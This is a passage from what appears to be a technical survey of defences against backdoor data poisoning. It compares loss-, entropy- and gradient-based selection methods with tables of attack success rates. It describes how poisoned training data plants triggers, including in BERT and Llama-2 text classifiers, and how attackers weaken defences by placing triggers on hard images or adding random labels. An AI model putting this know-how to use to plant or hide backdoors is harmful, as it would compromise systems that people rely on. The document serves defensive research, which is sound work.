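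Zhao and Wressnegger therefore keep the images about which the network stays uncertain. One score they tried, EL2N, sums the length of f(x) − y over several epochs. PRL also ranks images by this length, but it keeps those with the smallest values, while Zhao and Wressnegger keep those with the largest. With 5% of the images poisoned, models trained on the selected images had an ASR of 2–6%, although a noticeable share of those images was still poisoned. Summing entropy over many epochs left almost no poisoned images in the selection. This was not enough against stealthier attacks such as WaNet, which slightly warps the image instead of adding a pattern, so their full defence also makes the network partly forget the uncertain images in each epoch to widen the gap in uncertainty between clean and poisoned images.

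Reversing the selection is also risky because, in a dataset with random label errors, the images with the largest EL2N values would include many of the mislabelled ones. A defender who does not know what kind of corruption the data contain therefore cannot tell from the loss alone which end of the ranking to discard.

No published experiment appears to test whether unmodified co-teaching fails in this way on backdoored data. Han and colleagues ran it only on flipped labels. The closest evidence comes from single-network methods such as SPL, which in Liu's experiments gave partial protection against the patch trigger and little against the blended trigger.

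### Trimmed loss on label errors and backdoors

Shen and Sanghavi tested small-loss selection on both problems. Their method, iterative trimmed loss minimisation (ITLM), works on the whole dataset instead of one batch at a time:

1. Train a network on all the examples.
2. Compute the loss of every example and keep the share α with the lowest losses.
3. Train a new network from random starting values on the examples kept.
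4. Return to step 2 with the new network, again ranking the full dataset.

Step 2 always goes back to the full dataset, so an example dropped in one round can return in the next. The fresh start in step 3 keeps the new network from inheriting what the previous one memorised.

For label noise, Shen and Sanghavi compared random errors with systematic ones, in which all the mislabelled images of a class get the same wrong label. They set α five percentage points below the true share of clean labels. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column is for a network trained only on the correctly labelled images.

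| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | ITLM | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% random | 73.60% | 88.23% | 90.72% |
| 30% systematic | 73.47% | 87.08% | 90.72% |
| 40% systematic | 62.03% | 81.01% | 90.14% |
| 50% random | 64.74% | 82.51% | 89.26% |

At an error rate of 30%, it made little difference whether the errors were random or systematic, so consistency alone does not explain why backdoors are difficult. When 30% of automobiles are labelled "airplane", training on the other 70%, which look the same, moves the network towards the right answer. No correctly labelled images contain the attacker's trigger, so nothing in the training data corrects the network's response to it.

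The backdoor experiment used 250 images from one class, each with an X-shaped or L-shaped mark and labelled as another class. They were 5% of a class and about 0.5% of the training set. Shen and Sanghavi set α to 0.98, so each round dropped about 1,000 images, four times the number of poisoned ones. They stopped training early in the first four rounds and trained fully in the fifth. In four experiments with different pairs of classes, ASR was 96.3–98.1% after ordinary training and 0.1–1.3% after ITLM. Clean accuracy changed by at most about half a percentage point. Shen and Sanghavi did not report poison accuracy.

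The method performed poorly without early stopping, which agrees with the argument about timing. With 250 poisoned images, the network at first fitted the clean images better, so the poisoned ones had high losses for a while. The low poisoning rate probably helped, because a batch of 256 images would contain only 1.3 poisoned images on average, compared with 13 at a rate of 5%.

The first round matters most. If it removes most of the poisoned images, too few remain for the next network to learn the trigger, and the poisoned images keep their high losses when that network ranks the full dataset. If the first network has learned the trigger, the poisoned images stay in the selection. Restarting from random weights does not help in that case, because the new network learns the same trigger from the same images.

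Shen and Sanghavi also analysed the method for linear models. Their main theorem covers data in which a limited share of the outputs are wrong but the inputs are intact. If α is below the true share of clean examples, each round at least halves the distance between the estimated and true parameters, apart from a remainder caused by measurement noise. The theorem does not apply to backdoors, because they alter the inputs as well.

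Another theorem about ITLM covers a case closer to a backdoor, where the data mix several groups and each group follows its own rule. ITLM converges to one group's rule if that group makes up a larger share of the data than the method keeps and the starting estimate is close enough to that rule. This is only an analogy for a deep network, but it suggests that the result there also depends on what the network has learned before the first selection.

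### Trimming without assuming that low loss means clean

ITLM did less well in a broader test. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, compared their defence with three earlier ones, including ITLM, in 24 settings of a standard dirty-label attack. Their defence succeeded in 22 settings. The best of the earlier three succeeded in 5, so ITLM succeeded in at most 5.

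Jin and colleagues' defence also selects low-loss images, but it does not assume that they are clean. It relies on what they call incompatibility, meaning that training on poisoned images does not help a network classify clean ones, and training on clean images does not help it fit the attacker's labels. The algorithm repeatedly trains on a random part of the current selection, ranks the whole dataset by loss and keeps the images with the lowest loss, selecting a smaller share each time. Ideally, the resulting group is either all clean or all poisoned. The algorithm sets this group aside and repeats the process on the rest until it has divided up the whole dataset.

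The algorithm then trains one network on each group and tests it on all the groups. If the network gets more than half of another group's labels right, it votes for that group, with a weight proportional to the number of images it trained on. The algorithm treats a group as clean if it receives more than half of the total vote weight. This requires clean images to be in the majority, which the threat model guarantees.

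The defence reduced ASR to below 1% in 134 of 165 attack settings on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on GTSRB. Poisoned images with a low loss don't undermine this method, because the low loss only groups them with other poisoned images.

### COLLIDER and the fading gradient signal

A different noisy-label method selects images by their gradients, that is, by how each image would change the network's parameters. Mirzasoleiman, Cao and Leskovec had argued that images with correct labels have similar gradients, while those of mislabelled images differ. Their method looks for a coreset, a small subset that can stand in for the whole dataset in training. It chooses a set S of at most k images that minimises

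Σᵢ minⱼ∈S dᵢⱼ,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the gradients of images i and j, and the sum runs over the whole dataset. An image surrounded by many similar gradients can represent all of them, so choosing it lowers the sum a great deal. An image with an unusual gradient represents little besides itself.

*COLLIDER* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2022) applied this method to backdoors. On CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, the gradients of poisoned images were scattered at first and still tended to be larger than those of clean images after three epochs. The differences gradually disappeared after the first few epochs, probably because a network that has learned the trigger fits the poisoned labels well, so the gradients of poisoned images shrink like those of other well-fitted images. The method can therefore distinguish poisoned images only for a limited part of training, much like ITLM.

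COLLIDER adds a measure that does not depend on the loss, called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). It describes how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance from a given point. On a flat surface, doubling the radius of a circle takes in about four times as many points. In three-dimensional space, doubling the radius of a sphere takes in about eight times as many. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate the LID of an image from the distances r₁ to rₖ to its k nearest neighbours:

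LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ/rₖ)].

If an image's four nearest neighbours are at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, its estimated LID is 1.7. If they are at 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, it is 10.5. The estimate is high when an image has no especially close neighbours and many that are almost equally far away. Dolatabadi and colleagues expected poisoned images to have a higher LID because a successful attack moves them away from the clean ones, and their measurements on CIFAR-10 generally confirmed this.

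The algorithm computes distances in the network's internal representation and compares each image only with others that have the same recorded label. It starts with the plain coreset method because an untrained network's representations are not yet meaningful. Once validation accuracy is steady, at epoch 30 in one experiment, it adds a penalty for choosing images with a high LID. It averages each image's LID over several epochs and permanently removes the images with the highest values.

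In the main experiments, 10% of target-class images were poisoned, about 1% of all CIFAR-10 images. In each epoch, both coreset methods trained on 30% of the data for CIFAR-10 and 40% for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Each cell gives ASR and then clean accuracy, both averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Patch, CIFAR-10 | Label-consistent, CIFAR-10 | Striped trigger, SVHN |
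|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0% / 92.2% | 100% / 92.5% | 77.4% / 95.8% |
| Plain coreset | 74.9% / 84.9% | 7.8% / 83.9% | 24.3% / 92.3% |
| COLLIDER | 4.8% / 80.7% | 5.2% / 82.1% | 6.2% / 89.7% |
| Spectral signatures | 1.2% / 92.1% | 0.5% / 92.2% | 77.3% / 95.4% |

Plain coreset selection, a noisy-label method, did worst against the patch attack, even though this is a dirty-label attack and so the one most like label noise. Its ASR also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 34.6 percentage points. Against the label-consistent attack, which is clean-label, the method performed almost as well as COLLIDER.

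COLLIDER reduced ASR to about 5% or 6% in all three cases, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, mostly because it trained on less than a third of the data. Spectral signatures achieved lower ASR and higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the method requires training the network twice and had no effect on the striped trigger. In the patch experiment, training took about 63 minutes with COLLIDER and 85 with spectral signatures. A larger coreset raised COLLIDER's clean accuracy but also its ASR, because it included more poisoned images. Dolatabadi and colleagues eased this trade-off by using the rejected images without their labels, which increased clean accuracy and lowered ASR.

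### Two networks with different training signals

Two networks trained on the same labels may learn the same trigger. *NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) instead trains a teacher and a student on different signals. The teacher trains normally on the recorded labels and learns the backdoor. The student trains on the teacher's predicted probabilities, after the algorithm removes the recorded class and rescales the others to sum to one.

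Suppose the teacher is given an image of a dog with the trigger, recorded as "truck", and assigns probabilities of 0.98 to "truck", 0.012 to "dog", 0.004 to "cat" and 0.004 to all other classes combined. Removing the attacker's label, "truck", and rescaling the rest gives 0.6 for "dog", 0.2 for "cat" and 0.2 for the other classes, so the student is trained to classify the image as most likely a dog. Huo and Wolter found that the true class was among the teacher's two most probable classes for more than 80% of images with a patch trigger, so even a backdoored network retains much of the information that the defender needs.

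The two networks then train together on a small trusted set. The student learns the true labels and learns to match the teacher's predictions, which are more accurate on clean images. The teacher also learns the true labels, and adjusts its internal representations to match the student's, which depend less on the trigger. In co-teaching, by contrast, each network only selects images for the other.

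Huo and Wolter tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, with a trusted set equal to 5% of the training data. The dirty-label attacks poisoned 10% of the training images, and the clean-label attacks poisoned 80% of the target class. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the teacher and the student before they train together, a backdoored network fine-tuned on trusted images, and the final student.

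| Attack | Teacher | Student | Fine-tuning only | NT-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 97.9% | 91.2% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| WaNet (warped image) | 92.3% | 85.4% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| BPP (reduced colours) | 99.2% | 96.7% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 100.0% | 45.9% | 54.4% | 1.9% |
| Refool (reflection, clean-label) | 90.7% | 78.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 86.5% | 71.9% | 14.1% | 9.0% |

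Removing the recorded label reduced the ASR of the three dirty-label attacks by only 3 to 7 percentage points. Most of the protection against them came from the trusted images, since fine-tuning alone did about as well as the full method. The experiment gives little reason to think that a second network could replace a trusted set against these attacks. The student did make a clear difference against the label-consistent attack, where ASR was 54.4% after fine-tuning alone and 1.9% after NT-ML.

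NT-ML also had the highest average poison accuracy of the six defences compared, 74.3%, but its average clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.0%. Its poison accuracy against Refool was only 43.7%, despite an ASR of 3.6%. Huo and Wolter suggest that Refool's reflections themselves make the images hard to recognise.

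## Low loss as a sign of poison

A network may fit backdoor examples before ordinary ones, so a defender can reverse small-loss selection and treat the images with the lowest losses early in training as suspects.

Li and colleagues built Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) on this rule in 2021. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. For all nine, the average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six it was almost zero on poisoned images after two epochs. It fell fastest for stronger attacks, and for the patch attack it fell faster at higher poisoning rates. Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot easily avoid this, because a trigger that a network learns slowly needs more poisoned images to work.

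Some classifiers also learn backdoors faster than others. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) introduces the backdoor learning slope, which measures how steeply the loss on backdoor examples falls as a model gradually learns them. Models with steeper slopes are more vulnerable.

### How Anti-Backdoor Learning works

Li and colleagues found that deleting the images with the lowest losses after about five epochs was an ineffective defence. The loss curves show only averages, and some poisoned images still have high losses at that point. Two of the attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Waiting longer doesn't help, because by epoch 20 many clean images have low losses too.

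ABL therefore changes the loss to keep the two groups apart, and then uses the suspects to remove the backdoor instead of just discarding them. In the experiments, training lasted 100 epochs:

1. For the first 20 epochs, the network trains on all the images with the modified loss sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where ℓ is the cross-entropy and γ is a threshold of 0.5.
2. The algorithm ranks the images by loss and isolates the 1% with the lowest values.
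3. The network trains normally on the full dataset for 60 epochs, to recover its clean accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, training raises the loss on the isolated images by gradient ascent, with a very small step size.

The threshold is a cross-entropy of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for the recorded label. Above it, the modified loss equals the ordinary loss. Below it, the sign changes, so a gradient step makes the network less confident in the label. This keeps the losses of clean images near 0.5. The same reversal applies to poisoned images, but according to Li and colleagues, the losses of those images drop too fast for the reversal to keep them near 0.5.

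That explanation is loose, but their measurements showed a clear separation. After adding a patch trigger to 10% of the images, they checked how many of the isolated images were poisoned.

| Dataset | Ordinary loss | Modified loss, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | 21% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary training put about 130 poisoned images among the 500 suspects, whereas a random choice would have included 50. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 also gave 100% precision. The flooding loss |ℓ − b| + b, an existing remedy for overfitting, isolated poisoned images about as well, as expected, since its gradient also changes sign at the threshold.

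The 500 isolated images leave about 4,500 poisoned ones in the training data. Gradient ascent can still work because all the poisoned images share a trigger and a target class, so breaking the link between the two on some images weakens it on the rest. Deleting the isolated images does not have this effect. When Li and colleagues removed the isolated 1% and retrained from scratch, ASR stayed at 100%. Relabelling them with a network trained on the remaining images did not help either. With 20% of the data isolated, removing it and retraining reduced ASR to 11.2%, and relabelling reduced it to 21.3%.

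Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced average ASR from 97.7% to 7.7%. The best of three earlier defences reached 20.4%, although it used 5% of the clean data. ABL's average clean accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 83.6% for undefended training. ABL was least effective against an attack that builds its trigger by combining ordinary image features, which had an ASR of 29.8% after the defence. At a poisoning rate of 70%, ABL held the patch attack to an ASR of 5.0%, but the blended attack succeeded 62.3% of the time.

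### Keeping the images a network is unsure about

Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection (ABCS), which Zhao and Wressnegger presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, applies the reversed rule to the whole dataset. It searches for a large group of images that are almost certainly clean, rather than the small, almost certainly poisoned group that ABL searches for. It does not try to recover every clean image.

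ABCS ranks images by cumulative entropy:

CENT(x) = (1/T) Σₜ [Hₜ(x) − minₜ] / (maxₜ − minₜ).

Hₜ(x) is the entropy of the network's prediction for image x in epoch t, and minₜ and maxₜ are the lowest and highest entropies for any training image in that epoch. The rescaling gives each of the T epochs similar weight, even though entropy falls as training proceeds.

Suppose a poisoned image has rescaled entropies of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 in four epochs, and an easy clean image has 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05. Their entropies are the same in the last epoch, but their averages are 0.18 and 0.44. The poisoned image has the lower average because the network became certain of it sooner.

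Zhao and Wressnegger compared scores from single epochs with scores averaged over epochs on CIFAR-10, with a blended trigger on 5% of the images. They tried entropy, the margin between the two most probable classes, and least confidence, which is one minus the highest probability. Single-epoch scores occasionally selected few poisoned images but more often many, especially late in training. Averaging entropy or the margin over epochs removed nearly all poisoned images from the selection, but averaged least confidence still selected many.

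The first of ABCS's three phases is a warm-up of 10 epochs of ordinary training, which determines how many images to keep. ABCS averages the entropy of the images whose recorded label the network already predicts, and counts the images whose cumulative entropy exceeds that average. Leaving wrongly predicted images out of the average matters for difficult data. On Tiny-ImageNet, including them shrank the selection from 82% of the dataset to 49% and lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 38.5%.

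The selection phase lasts 40 epochs, and each epoch has three steps:

1. The network trains on the whole dataset.
2. It partly unlearns the images with above-average entropy, by training on smoothed versions of their labels.
3. ABCS computes every image's entropy again and adds it to the cumulative score.

Label smoothing moves some of a label's probability to the other classes. With C classes and a smoothing factor ε, the recorded class gets 1 − ε + ε/C and every other class gets ε/C. Zhao and Wressnegger used ε = 0.9, which on CIFAR-10 gives 0.19 to the recorded class and 0.09 to each of the others. That target has an entropy of 2.27, just below the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. A penalty on changes to the network's parameters helps preserve what the network has learned.

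ABL unlearns images suspected of being poisoned, whereas ABCS unlearns images that are probably clean, to widen the gap in uncertainty between clean and poisoned images. Smoothing gives the network a fixed target, while gradient ascent can increase the loss without limit.

In the last phase, a new network trains from scratch on the images with the highest cumulative entropy, using ordinary cross-entropy.

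Zhao and Wressnegger tested both defences on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. The table shows their ASR for the dirty-label attacks next to Li and colleagues' 2021 results for ABL, which were obtained with 10% poisoning and a smaller network.

| Attack | ABL, 2021 | ABL, 2026 | ABCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Blend | 16.2% | 35.0% | 0.8% |
| IAB (a different trigger for each image) | 18.5% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
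| WaNet (warped image) | not tested | 60.0% | 0.9% |
| ISSBA (invisible, different for each image) | not tested | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Low Frequency | not tested | 41.4% | 3.0% |
| Adaptive Blend | not tested | 62.4% | 5.7% |

ABCS selected 54–58% of the images. Against the patch and blended attacks, its selection contained no poisoned images. Against Adaptive Blend, which puts only random pieces of the trigger on each training image, about 0.5% of the selection was poisoned, roughly 150 of the original 2,500 poisoned images. Across all eight attacks, including a clean-label one, ABCS averaged 94.4% clean accuracy, the same as without a defence, while ABL averaged 88.6%.

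The final network trains on little more than half of the data, so on CIFAR-10 the whole procedure took 0.97 times as long as ordinary training, which took about an hour and a half. It took 0.75 times as long on GTSRB and 1.25 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet, where ABCS kept more images.

### Easy clean images

Some clean images, such as a sharp photograph of a typical truck, also have a low loss early in training. Mistaking them for poison is a serious error in ABL, because gradient ascent on them damages what the model has learned from clean data. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists a later refinement, PIPD, that isolates images progressively to reduce such false positives.

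ABCS leaves out easy clean images, which does little harm on CIFAR-10 because many of them are similar. It does more harm when the data contain less repetition. Zhao and Wressnegger first reduced CIFAR-10 to its most informative half and then poisoned it, as an attacker who knew the defence might do. ABCS kept 75–77% of the remaining images, and clean accuracy was between one and two percentage points lower than with undefended training. ASR stayed at or below 4.4%.

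### Backdoors that a network learns slowly

The reversed rule fails if a network learns the backdoor no faster than the ordinary classes. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, confirms that the loss usually falls much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and faster still at higher poisoning rates. But in some cases with BadNets, a simple patch attack, the loss on poisoned images was not lower than on clean ones.

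WaNet is a clearer example of a slow backdoor, because warping an image leaves no distinctive pattern of pixels for the network to learn. The attack also warps other images at random but keeps their correct labels, which forces the network to learn one particular warp instead of reacting to any warped image. In Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments, there are twice as many of these images as poisoned ones.

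ABL's average ASR against WaNet on CIFAR-10 was 60.0%, with a standard deviation of 48.8 points over five runs, so ABL removed the backdoor almost completely in some runs and left it almost intact in others. On Tiny-ImageNet, ASR was 94.8%. Zhao and Wressnegger used a threshold of 0.5 for every attack, although they describe ABL as sensitive to it. A threshold tuned to WaNet might have worked better, but a defender who does not know the attack cannot tune for it.

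A network trained on the half of the dataset selected by cumulative entropy alone still had a fairly high ASR. Adding the warm-up reduced the number of poisoned images among those selected, and unlearning the uncertain images reduced it further. With the full method, about 0.2% of the selected images were poisoned. EL2N, the loss-based score that had worked moderately well against the blended trigger, failed against WaNet.

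An attacker can also make a model learn a fast trigger more slowly by choosing which images to poison. Zhao and Wressnegger put the triggers on difficult images, the 5% with the highest cumulative entropy. Under ABCS, the ASR rose to 6.4% for WaNet and 11.7% for Adaptive Blend. This choice also weakened WaNet itself, as its ASR without a defence fell to 79.1%.

### Few poisoned images, or none

A model learns the trigger more slowly when the poisoning rate is low, which narrows the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images. At 1%, ABCS selected a few more poisoned images but kept ASR below 5%. In Li and colleagues' experiments, ABL did slightly better at 1% than at 10%, with an ASR at 1% of 8.6% against the blended attack and 13.4% against IAB. At this lower rate, 500 isolated images can include every poisoned one, which may outweigh the smaller gap.

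Lower poisoning rates create a problem for any method that isolates a fixed share of the training data. With 100 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, at least 400 of the 500 images ABL isolates would be clean. Neither paper reports testing its defence at such a low rate, although Li and colleagues note that some attacks need no more than 100 poisoned images.

If the dataset contains no poison, ABL unlearns 500 good images, and ABCS discards a large part of the data for no benefit. Zhao and Wressnegger measured the cost in clean accuracy:

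| Unpoisoned dataset | Ordinary training | ABL | ABCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| GTSRB | 98.4% | 91.8% | 98.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 62.2% | 37.5% | 61.2% |

In the 2021 experiments, ABL reduced accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 only from 89.1% to 88.4%. The later test used a different network and schedule, with only five epochs of gradient ascent, so the two results are hard to reconcile. But they show that ABL's drop in accuracy on clean data depends heavily on the set-up.

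### Label errors and a backdoor in the same dataset

A defender who collects data from the web may face ordinary label errors as well as a backdoor. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images have random wrong labels and another 2,500 are poisoned. Suppose also that, at some point in training, the randomly mislabelled images have the highest losses and the poisoned images have the lowest.

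| Images the defender drops | Images left | Random errors among them | Poisoned among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 10% | 5% |
| The 7,500 with the highest losses | 42,500 | 0% | 5.9% |
| The 25,000 with the lowest losses | 25,000 | 20% | 0% |
| Both groups | 17,500 | 0% | 0% |

Each rule removes one kind of bad label and leaves a higher proportion of the other. Dropping both the lowest-loss and highest-loss examples works in this idealised case, but it leaves only 35% of the data, without the easiest or hardest images. It also requires an epoch at which the network has fitted the trigger but has not begun to memorise the random errors. There may be no such epoch for a backdoor that the network learns slowly, such as WaNet.

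Entropy partly avoids the conflict because it does not depend on the recorded label. Suppose an image of a truck is labelled "frog", and the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.95 and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. The loss is 5.2, high enough for a small-loss method to treat the image as very suspicious, but the entropy is only 0.31. Selection by cumulative entropy would therefore tend to discard this image along with the poisoned ones. Later, as the network begins to memorise "frog", it divides the probability between the two classes and the entropy rises, so the image might still be selected. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test ABCS on data containing both poison and random label errors in ordinary images.

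In another test, the attacker again put triggers on 5% of CIFAR-10, but gave some of the triggered images random labels instead of the target label. With enough random labels, the network was often less certain about poisoned images than about clean ones during the first 30 epochs, the opposite of the pattern ABCS relies on. Each table cell gives ASR without a defence and then with ABCS.

| Attack | 10% random labels | 30% | 50% |
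|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.3% / 3.4% | 92.0% / 6.6% | 73.2% / 16.6% |
| Blend | 95.0% / 2.4% | 85.1% / 3.9% | 64.7% / 9.7% |
| IAB | 98.8% / 5.7% | 89.5% / 9.8% | 71.3% / 30.0% |
| WaNet | 90.5% / 3.3% | 80.9% / 3.4% | 78.6% / 8.7% |

Adding label noise to a backdoor thus helps the attacker evade the defence but makes the attack weaker when there is no defence. When half of the labels were random, IAB succeeded against ABCS 30.0% of the time, five times as often as when 10% were random, but its success rate without a defence fell by more than a quarter.

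### A weak model that absorbs the trigger

Denoised Product-of-Experts (DPoE) treats the two problems separately instead of ranking all the examples on one scale. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, designed it for text classification, where a trigger may be a rare word, a fixed sentence or a particular sentence structure. (The first author is Qin Liu, not the author of the doctoral thesis.)

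DPoE trains two models together. The weak one, called the trigger-only model, consists of just the first few layers of a language model. It can learn a simple shortcut such as "this word means Sports" more easily than the full task. The main model has all the layers. If b is the trigger-only model's vector of class probabilities and p the main model's, the combined prediction is

softmax(log p + β log b),

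where β sets the influence of the trigger-only model. Training lowers the cross-entropy of the combined prediction and updates both models. After training, the defender uses only the main model.

Combining the predictions weakens the training signal that would teach the main model the trigger. Suppose a news article about world politics carries the trigger and the label "Sports", and β is 1. The trigger-only model gives "Sports" a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three topics 0.01. The main model gives "World" 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them gives "Sports" 0.92 in the combined prediction. Training pushes the main model towards the recorded label in proportion to one minus that probability, so the push is proportional to 0.08, compared with 0.9 if the main model trained alone. When an article has no trigger and the trigger-only model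 spreads its probability evenly, the combined prediction equals the main model's, so training is unaffected.

This arrangement came from work on removing misleading shortcuts from correctly labelled data. In a dirty-label attack, the label is wrong as well, so whatever push remains on the main model points in the wrong direction. An ordinary label error is harder still, because it offers the weak model no shortcut to absorb. Liu and colleagues therefore added a denoising step to the main model and tried four versions of it:

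- R-Drop runs each text through the model twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and penalises differences between the two predictions.
- Label smoothing softens the recorded labels, as in ABCS.
- Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second loss term that treats the model's own prediction as the reference and measures how far the recorded label departs from it.
- Reweighting reduces the influence of texts about which the trigger-only model is very confident.

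The reweighting version applies the reversed rule more gently, since high confidence in the recorded label means low loss. Liu and colleagues also used the rule to choose settings such as β without a trusted set. After training, they collected texts on which the trigger-only model was very confident and the main model was not, and treated these as probably poisoned. They treated texts with the opposite pattern as probably clean. A good setting gives the main model low accuracy on the first group, whose labels are mostly wrong, and high accuracy on the second.

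The DPoE experiments used BERT, a fairly small language model, on film-review sentiment (SST-2), offensive tweets (OffensEval) and news topics (AG News). The poisoning rate was 5% for the word trigger and 20% for the sentence-structure trigger. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), then clean accuracy.

| Training method | SST-2, word | SST-2, structure | AG News, word | AG News, structure |
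|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.8% / 90.9% | 95.8% / 89.7% | 99.95% / 94.5% | 99.8% / 94.5% |
| Two models, no denoising | 10.0% / 90.6% | 29.1% / 89.5% | 1.0% / 89.8% | 12.7% / 90.3% |
| DPoE with R-Drop | 6.1% / 91.2% | 23.0% / 88.9% | 0.9% / 94.9% | 11.3% / 92.5% |
| DPoE with reweighting | 7.0% / 91.6% | 14.7% / 89.3% | 1.7% / 92.8% | 15.2% / 93.7% |
| Ordinary training on clean data | 11.2% / 91.2% | 25.2% / 91.2% | 0.7% / 94.5% | 5.2% / 94.5% |

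The ASR of 23.0% on SST-2 is below the 25.2% measured for a model that was never trained on the trigger. That baseline is high probably because rewriting a review into an unusual structure can obscure its sentiment. SST-2 has only two classes, so any triggered review not assigned to the target class gets its true label, and poison accuracy is 100% minus ASR.

The weak model provided most of the protection. Denoising mainly restored clean accuracy, most visibly on AG News, where R-Drop raised it from 89.8% to 94.9% in the word-trigger test. No version was best in every test, and symmetric cross-entropy sometimes strengthened the backdoor. It raised the attack success rate from 9.7% to 19.3% when all three kinds of trigger were mixed in the AG News data.

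DPoE with R-Drop also worked on Llama-2-7B, a much larger language model. Against mixed triggers, it reduced ASR from 93.6% to 6.3% on OffensEval and from 91.9% to 16.3% on SST-2, while lowering clean accuracy by about half a percentage point on each dataset.

Liu and colleagues did not add random label errors to the poisoned data, so the only known wrong labels were the attacker's. The best indication that DPoE also copes with ordinary errors is that R-Drop raised BERT's accuracy on unpoisoned OffensEval from 83.5% to 85.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the original dataset already contains some wrong labels. On unpoisoned AG News, however, R-Drop slightly lowered accuracy, from 94.5% to 94.4%.

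## Splitting the data and replacing suspect labels

A picture of a truck mislabelled "cat" can still be useful for training, but a method that discards the whole example loses the picture as well as the label. Semi-supervised learning avoids this loss by training on some examples with their labels and on others without. DivideMix, a method for noisy labels, removes the labels it identifies as probably wrong and keeps the images. Several backdoor defences also do this, but they select the suspect labels differently.

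### How DivideMix works

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, combined loss-based selection with MixMatch, an existing method of semi-supervised learning. (The first author is Junnan Li, not the first author of *Anti-Backdoor Learning*.) As in co-teaching, two networks train side by side:

1. Both networks train on all the images with their recorded labels. This warm-up lasts 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100.
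2. At the start of every later epoch, each network computes its loss on every training image. The algorithm fits a mixture of two Gaussian curves to these losses, one for low losses and one for high losses.
3. The algorithm works out the probability w that an image belongs to the low-loss curve. Images with w of at least 0.5 form the labelled set, and the rest lose their labels.
4. Each network trains on the split that came from the other network's losses.

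If the low-loss curve has mean μ₁ and spread σ₁ and accounts for a share π₁ of the images, and the high-loss curve has μ₂, σ₂ and π₂, then an image with loss ℓ has

w = π₁N(ℓ; μ₁, σ₁) / [π₁N(ℓ; μ₁, σ₁) + π₂N(ℓ; μ₂, σ₂)],

where N is the height of the curve at ℓ. Suppose the losses run from 0 to 1, and 80% of the images follow a curve with mean 0.1 and spread 0.1, while 20% follow one with mean 0.7 and spread 0.2. An image with a loss of 0.3 then has a w of 0.89 and keeps its label. At a loss of 0.4, w is 0.21 and the image loses its label. Co-teaching needs the noise rate to decide how many images to drop, but here the fitted curves decide it.

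The algorithm also adjusts the labels it keeps. If y is the recorded label, written as a vector with a single 1, and p is the network's average prediction over randomly altered copies of the image, the refined label is

wy + (1 − w)p.

For an unlabelled image, the algorithm averages both networks' predictions on altered copies of it and uses the result as a pseudo-label. It then sharpens both kinds of label by squaring each probability and rescaling, so that 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31.

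In the MixMatch step, the algorithm blends each image with another that it draws at random from the labelled and unlabelled images in the batch, and blends their labels in the same proportion. With the settings for CIFAR-10, the first image keeps 64% of the weight on average. The training loss is

L = L_X + λᵤL_U + L_reg.

L_X is the cross-entropy on the blended labelled images. L_U is the squared difference between prediction and pseudo-label on the unlabelled images, which is less sensitive to wrong guesses than cross-entropy because it is bounded. L_reg discourages the network from putting every image in the same class. Li and colleagues chose λᵤ using a small validation set, and set it to zero for CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise. Even then, the unlabelled images affect training because the algorithm blends them into the labelled ones.

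DivideMix tolerates far more label noise than earlier methods. With 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy over the last ten epochs averaged 57.9% for ordinary training and 94.4% for DivideMix. With 40% asymmetric noise, which mislabels images only as similar classes, such as deer as horses, the averages were 72.3% and 92.1%.

Asymmetric noise needed an extra precaution, which matters for backdoors. A network learned these more regular errors quickly during the warm-up, so most images had losses near zero and the two curves could not separate the mislabelled images from the rest. Li and colleagues therefore penalised confident predictions during the warm-up by subtracting the prediction's entropy from the cross-entropy loss.

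### DivideMix on poisoned data

The DivideMix experiments do not include backdoors, but the algorithm's steps show what to expect if a network learns the trigger during the warm-up. The loss curves from Anti-Backdoor Learning suggest that a network is likely to learn a strong trigger that early.

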